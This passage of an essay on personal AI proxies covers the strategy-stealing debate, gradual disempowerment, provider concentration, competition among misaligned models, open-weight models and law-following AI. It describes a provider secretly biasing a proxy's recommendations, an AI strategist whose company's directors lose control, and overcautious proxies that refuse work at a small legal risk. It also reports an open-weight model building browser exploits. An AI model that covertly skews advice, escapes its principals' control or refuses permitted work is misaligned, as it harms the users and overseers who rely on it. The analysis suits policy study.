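Wei Dai objects more broadly that an agent that respects its user's mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Suppose Ruth's proxy advises her to move $10,000 of her pension from a cautious fund into shares, and she refuses because she remembers a market crash. An agent with no user to consult would have bought the shares. If the cautious fund earns 5% a year and shares earn 7%, Ruth's $10,000 will grow to about $43,000 after 30 years, while the same sum in shares would grow to about $76,000.

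Christiano again replied that the agent could be given a broader instruction. Ruth can ask her proxy to gain influence she can use later, and to keep her in control of it. The proxy can then use everything it knows about which resources are worth having, including whatever a misaligned AI would know. Christiano argued that even a proxy that understood nothing about Ruth could pursue a plan useful for many different long-term goals.

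Wei Dai answered with an example from chess. A person playing a superhuman program may know that the program is getting the better position and still be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to let another program choose every move, but then the person is no longer making the decisions.

How much deferring to Ruth weakens her proxy therefore depends on which decisions she keeps for herself. The proxy can play the game about as well as a rival if she sets the goal and can stop it at any time, but not if she wants to understand and approve every move. However, the proxy also has to interpret "keep me in control", and Ruth may be unable to tell whether she still controls a plan she doesn't understand. Christiano accepts this, which is why he defines control by what she would think on reflection. The reply therefore works only if the proxy's training has succeeded.

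How much Ruth loses when her proxy defers to her also depends on what it is competing for. She loses very little in a bicycle sale, because Owen's proxy has to ask him questions too, but more in a race against agents whose owners have told them not to ask.

### Losing influence while every agent obeys

In the strategy-stealing argument, the opponent is a misaligned AI. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors described a danger they called *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming more capable. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people partly because they need people to work, create and fight. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen even if each institution is only trying to keep up with its competitors and each AI system is doing what its operator asked.

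The group recommends giving everyone a proxy, among other remedies. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that this would help but not be enough. He starts with an illustrative split in which individuals hold 60% of the power to act in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If individuals get AI agents, corporations and states will get them too, and theirs will probably be better.

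With his numbers, suppose proxies make every individual twice as effective, while larger budgets make corporations and states three times as effective. The individuals' share is then:

(60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 20 × 3) = 50%

Every person can do twice as much as before, yet people's share has fallen from 60% to 50%.

Big companies can already afford better lawyers than Ruth can. Kulveit argues that AI makes this worse because companies have so far relied on human brains. If Ruth sues one today, its case can't be much cleverer than the best person working on it. In future, her cheap agent may face a far more capable one. He adds that human brains are better suited to running a person than a corporation, which has to divide its thinking among many employees who misunderstand one another. AI removes that handicap, because even if the company's agents were no smarter than Ruth's, they would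 share information and a single goal, while her neighbours' agents would not.

Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect bargaining. The market experiments described earlier suggest that the stronger agent gets a better deal but doesn't take everything. But those experiments covered single sales, and a small advantage could add up over thousands of dealings.

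The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of the disempowerment story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, which isn't the same as humanity losing control. People would still own the companies and machines after wages disappeared, so all income would go to human owners. If AI systems somehow earned money, governments could tax it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers, and they are few enough to reach an agreement before losing power themselves. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

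This is a good reply to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it doesn't show that Ruth would keep hers. If she earns $50,000 a year and has $20,000 in savings, then without her wage she would have about $1,000 a year at a 5% return. Even if AI made her savings ten times as productive, she would have only $10,000 a year. She would need a share of other people's gains, and she would depend on the government to provide it even though it no longer needed her work.

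The reply also assumes that leaders would act on their advisers' warnings, but competition might prevent this. For example, two companies might each put an AI system in charge of strategy. One tells its system to make the company as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its directors must stay in control. If this restriction slows the second company down, the first will win, though its directors may no longer be running it. But shareholders and governments have strong reasons to forbid the first company's strategy, so the outcome depends on how much the restriction slows a company down, which nobody has measured.

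Both sides assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes in its critique of these scenarios. If AI progress stopped while companies still needed human workers, Ruth would keep the bargaining power that her work gives her.

Kulveit's own answer is a state that aims to strengthen its citizens. A commenter on Kulveit's post proposes that a government give every citizen an equally powerful agent, adjusted to that person's values, and that the agents debate under fixed rules in something like a giant parliament. The commenter argues that in an open market, the agents that outcompeted the others would belong to people who were already rich or willing to let their agents run with little supervision. The parliament would remove the advantage of wealth in these debates. It would also make one government responsible for building and running every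 citizen's representative.

### The company behind the agent

Millions of people could have their own proxies and still depend on a handful of companies. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, counted four substantive providers of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Many more companies release models that anyone can download, but most users of those models also choose from only a few.

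A provider can change the model, set its default behaviour, read its logs, raise the price or close Ruth's account. It can also make her proxy slightly favour the provider's partners. Suppose two pension funds are equally good for her, and her proxy recommends the partner's fund 55% of the time instead of 50%. Over 20 choices, she would see it recommended about 11 times instead of about 10 and suspect nothing. Someone who tested the same choice 10,000 times would see it recommended about 5,500 times, while an unbiased proxy would rarely recommend it more than 5,100 times.

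Philosophers have debated the same problem for AI advisers that help people work out who they want to become. Queloz worries that such advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a proposed design for these advisers should rule out interference by third parties, provided that developers honour it. That condition is hard to guarantee, because the developer may be the one that gains from interfering.

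### Can competition keep providers honest?

If Ruth can switch providers, each has some reason to treat her well. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proved that competition can give a user nearly everything she would get from a perfectly aligned model, even if every provider's model is misaligned.

The main condition is that the user's interests are close to a weighted average of the providers' interests. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the *convex hull*. The condition is:

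u(*a*, *y*) ≈ w₁U₁(*a*, *y*) + … + wₖUₖ(*a*, *y*) + c

Here u is how good action *a* is for the user in world state *y*, U₁ to Uₖ are how good it is for each provider, the weights w can't be negative, and c is a constant.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems made by competing drug companies. Each system wants patients to get better but also prefers its own company's drug. In the version below, each company adds 3 points to its own drug:

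| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Company A's score | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Company B's score | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Company C's score | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Average of the three companies | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Companies B and C each rank their own drug first, which is wrong for the patient. But the average in every column is the patient's benefit plus 1, so the biases cancel and the average ranks the drugs correctly.

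In one version of the model, the doctor tests every system and uses only the best one, so she doesn't have to calculate the companies' average. Suppose all the systems on offer serve her worse than an honest one would. Honest advice would raise her score, and because her score rises and falls with the companies' average, at least one company's score would rise too. For example, if company C's system is winning customers and always recommends drug C, company B scores 4, but it would score 6 if the doctor prescribed drug A. Company B therefore gains by offering an honest system, and the doctor will switch to it, so the market can't settle on systems that serve her badly.

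In other versions, the doctor talks to all the systems before deciding. Collina and colleagues get similar results for these versions, but they need extra assumptions about what the doctor could learn from an honest system.

They also tested whether an average of biased models can come close to a person's judgement. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's values, had a language model reword it 100 times, and used each version to judge 1,000 ethical situations. The best weighted average matched the original prompt's judgements much better than any single version did. A similar test with film ratings by real people gave the same result.

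This is a strong theorem, and its condition is much weaker than requiring any one company to be aligned. But rewording a prompt produces errors in many directions, while real companies may share a bias. If every provider earns a commission when Ruth sells quickly, they all overvalue a quick sale by the same amount. Averaging across them doesn't remove that bias, so adding providers helps only if their interests differ.

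The theorem also requires a user who can tell which system serves her best. Participants in Project Deal couldn't tell when they had the weaker agent, so Ruth would probably need published tests for competition to work. Collina and colleagues also show that without competition, the averaging condition doesn't guarantee the best result. Four providers that know one another's prices and products might compete less than the model assumes.

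### Running a model of one's own

Ruth could also leave the big providers and use an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can alter her copy without her permission, and its developer can't cut off her access.

These models are now close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average gap between January and May 2026 at four months.

An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be the better guide to unfamiliar work. Even a 10-month delay would matter little when Ruth sells a bicycle, but it could matter if a company's agent tried to break into her agent.

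Size is a bigger obstacle for most people. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of them. Ruth could run a smaller, weaker model at home or pay a hosting company to run the large one. The host could read her messages unless she took special precautions, but she could move to another host and keep the same model. She would still depend on whoever trained it, because any bias the developer had built in would remain in the downloaded weights.

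Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes a way to get some of this independence from closed models. Governments would require AI developers to let other companies fine-tune their models. The developer would keep the weights on its own computers, but Ruth could choose who trained her proxy to be loyal to her, perhaps a consumer association or a trade union.

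This would create competition in loyalty even if only four companies could afford to build the underlying models. But those companies would still control the hardware and could make outside versions slow or expensive. Some personal layers would be easier to move to a new model than others. Ruth's written instructions would work with any model, but added weights fit only the model they were trained on. Critics also doubt that such schemes would survive politically, because the governments and companies that would have to protect people's agents are the ones those agents might oppose.

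### The dangers of each arrangement

A single coordinator avoids the race between rich and poor users' agents, and no user can order it to attack another user. But whoever controls it controls everybody's agent. People who object have no other system to represent them, and a government or company that captured the coordinator could use it to stay in power.

One system also means that everyone shares its errors. Suppose any AI system has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. The table compares one system for everybody with ten unrelated systems that each serve a tenth of the population:

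| | One system | Ten unrelated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of people affected | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that somebody is affected | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that everybody is affected | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

A fault is much more likely to occur somewhere among ten companies' systems than in a single system, but the other nine will usually still be working. People can compare the faulty system with the rest, switch away from it and use the others to help repair the damage. This advantage disappears if all ten companies build on the same model, because a fault in that model can affect all ten systems at once.

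Loyal proxies bring the opposite danger, because some users want to hurt people. Suppose 10 million people have proxies and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, would use theirs to attempt something terrible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Better defences that cut each attempt's chance to 0.1% would lower the overall chance to about 10%. If the number of users then grew to 100 million, it would return to 63%, so defences have to keep improving as use grows just to hold the risk steady.

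Attackers can use AI to exploit a software flaw before users receive the fix. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies it can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Because an attacker needs only one success, defenders have to update every computer. Proxies could help by installing updates within minutes, but only after Firefox releases them.

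| Arrangement | Who could turn it against its users | How far one error spreads | Who can stop a user from harming others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | Whoever runs or captures it | To everyone | The operator, but nobody can easily stop the operator |
| Proxies on a few companies' models | Each company, against its own users | To all of one company's users | The company, through the model's safeguards |
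| Proxies on open-weight models | The developer, through a hidden bias, or the host | To every copy until its owner replaces it | The host or the police, since users can train the safeguards away |

In the middle arrangement, a company can refuse to help its worst users, and users can leave a company that abuses them. These checks weaken if the companies coordinate or if the most dangerous users move to open-weight models. No arrangement in the table gives users full independence and also stops every dangerous user.

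### Obeying the law before the user

One way to limit loyal agents is to have them put the law ahead of their principals. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues made the fullest case for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which argues that AI agents in high-stakes positions, such as those in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents that would break the law when told to "AI henchmen". They point out that language models can already read laws and reason about them, so developers could train agents to follow a broad range of existing law instead of having programmers translate each law into code, as earlier writers expected.

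O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties directly on the agents. The law currently treats Ruth's proxy as her instrument, so a court can punish only her or the company behind it. The researchers compare the change to the invention of the corporation, which also has legal duties of its own.

The proposal suits personal proxies well in simple cases. A proxy that puts the law first won't steal for Ruth or help her poison a neighbour's dog, even if she tells it to. The proposal doesn't require a theory of good values, and the rules come from a public process, so she can vote to change them. Her proxy can also bargain hard over the $60, which it might not be free to do if it had to serve society as a whole.

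Requiring proxies to obey the law does less to prevent legal harms, since a proxy could still exploit loopholes, jump queues or match a rival's prices. The law is also often unclear in advance. If Ruth's landlord won't repair the heating, withholding rent may be legal, illegal, or legal only after she has given written notice, depending on where she lives. A proxy that refuses whenever it sees a small risk of illegality would put her at a disadvantage against a landlord whose agent takes more chances. It could instead explain the risk and let her decide in uncertain civil matters, but refuse anything that is clearly a serious crime.

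The provider can enforce the rule by training it into its model and monitoring how people use it. But training fails if a user can remove it, as with an open-weight model, and the provider can't be relied on to enforce the law against itself. Courts can punish users and providers afterwards, but a fine comes too late if the harm is a pandemic. Other people's agents could refuse to deal with a proxy that no independent tester has approved, though a private approval scheme could shut out honest newcomers.

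Governments have the clearest right to enforce the law, but they also write it. Suppose Ruth and her neighbours are organising a rent strike and the government bans such strikes. Today, the government would need police officers willing to make arrests and juries willing to convict. If every proxy put the law first, the tenants' proxies would all stop helping on the day the ban took effect. They might even refuse to explain how the tenants could resist the ban.

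O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by focusing on government agents, because the same rule would apply to officials. An agent working for a minister would have to refuse an order that violated the constitution. This would protect Ruth only if courts that the minister doesn't control decided what the constitution allows, and someone outside the government tested whether its agents refuse such orders.
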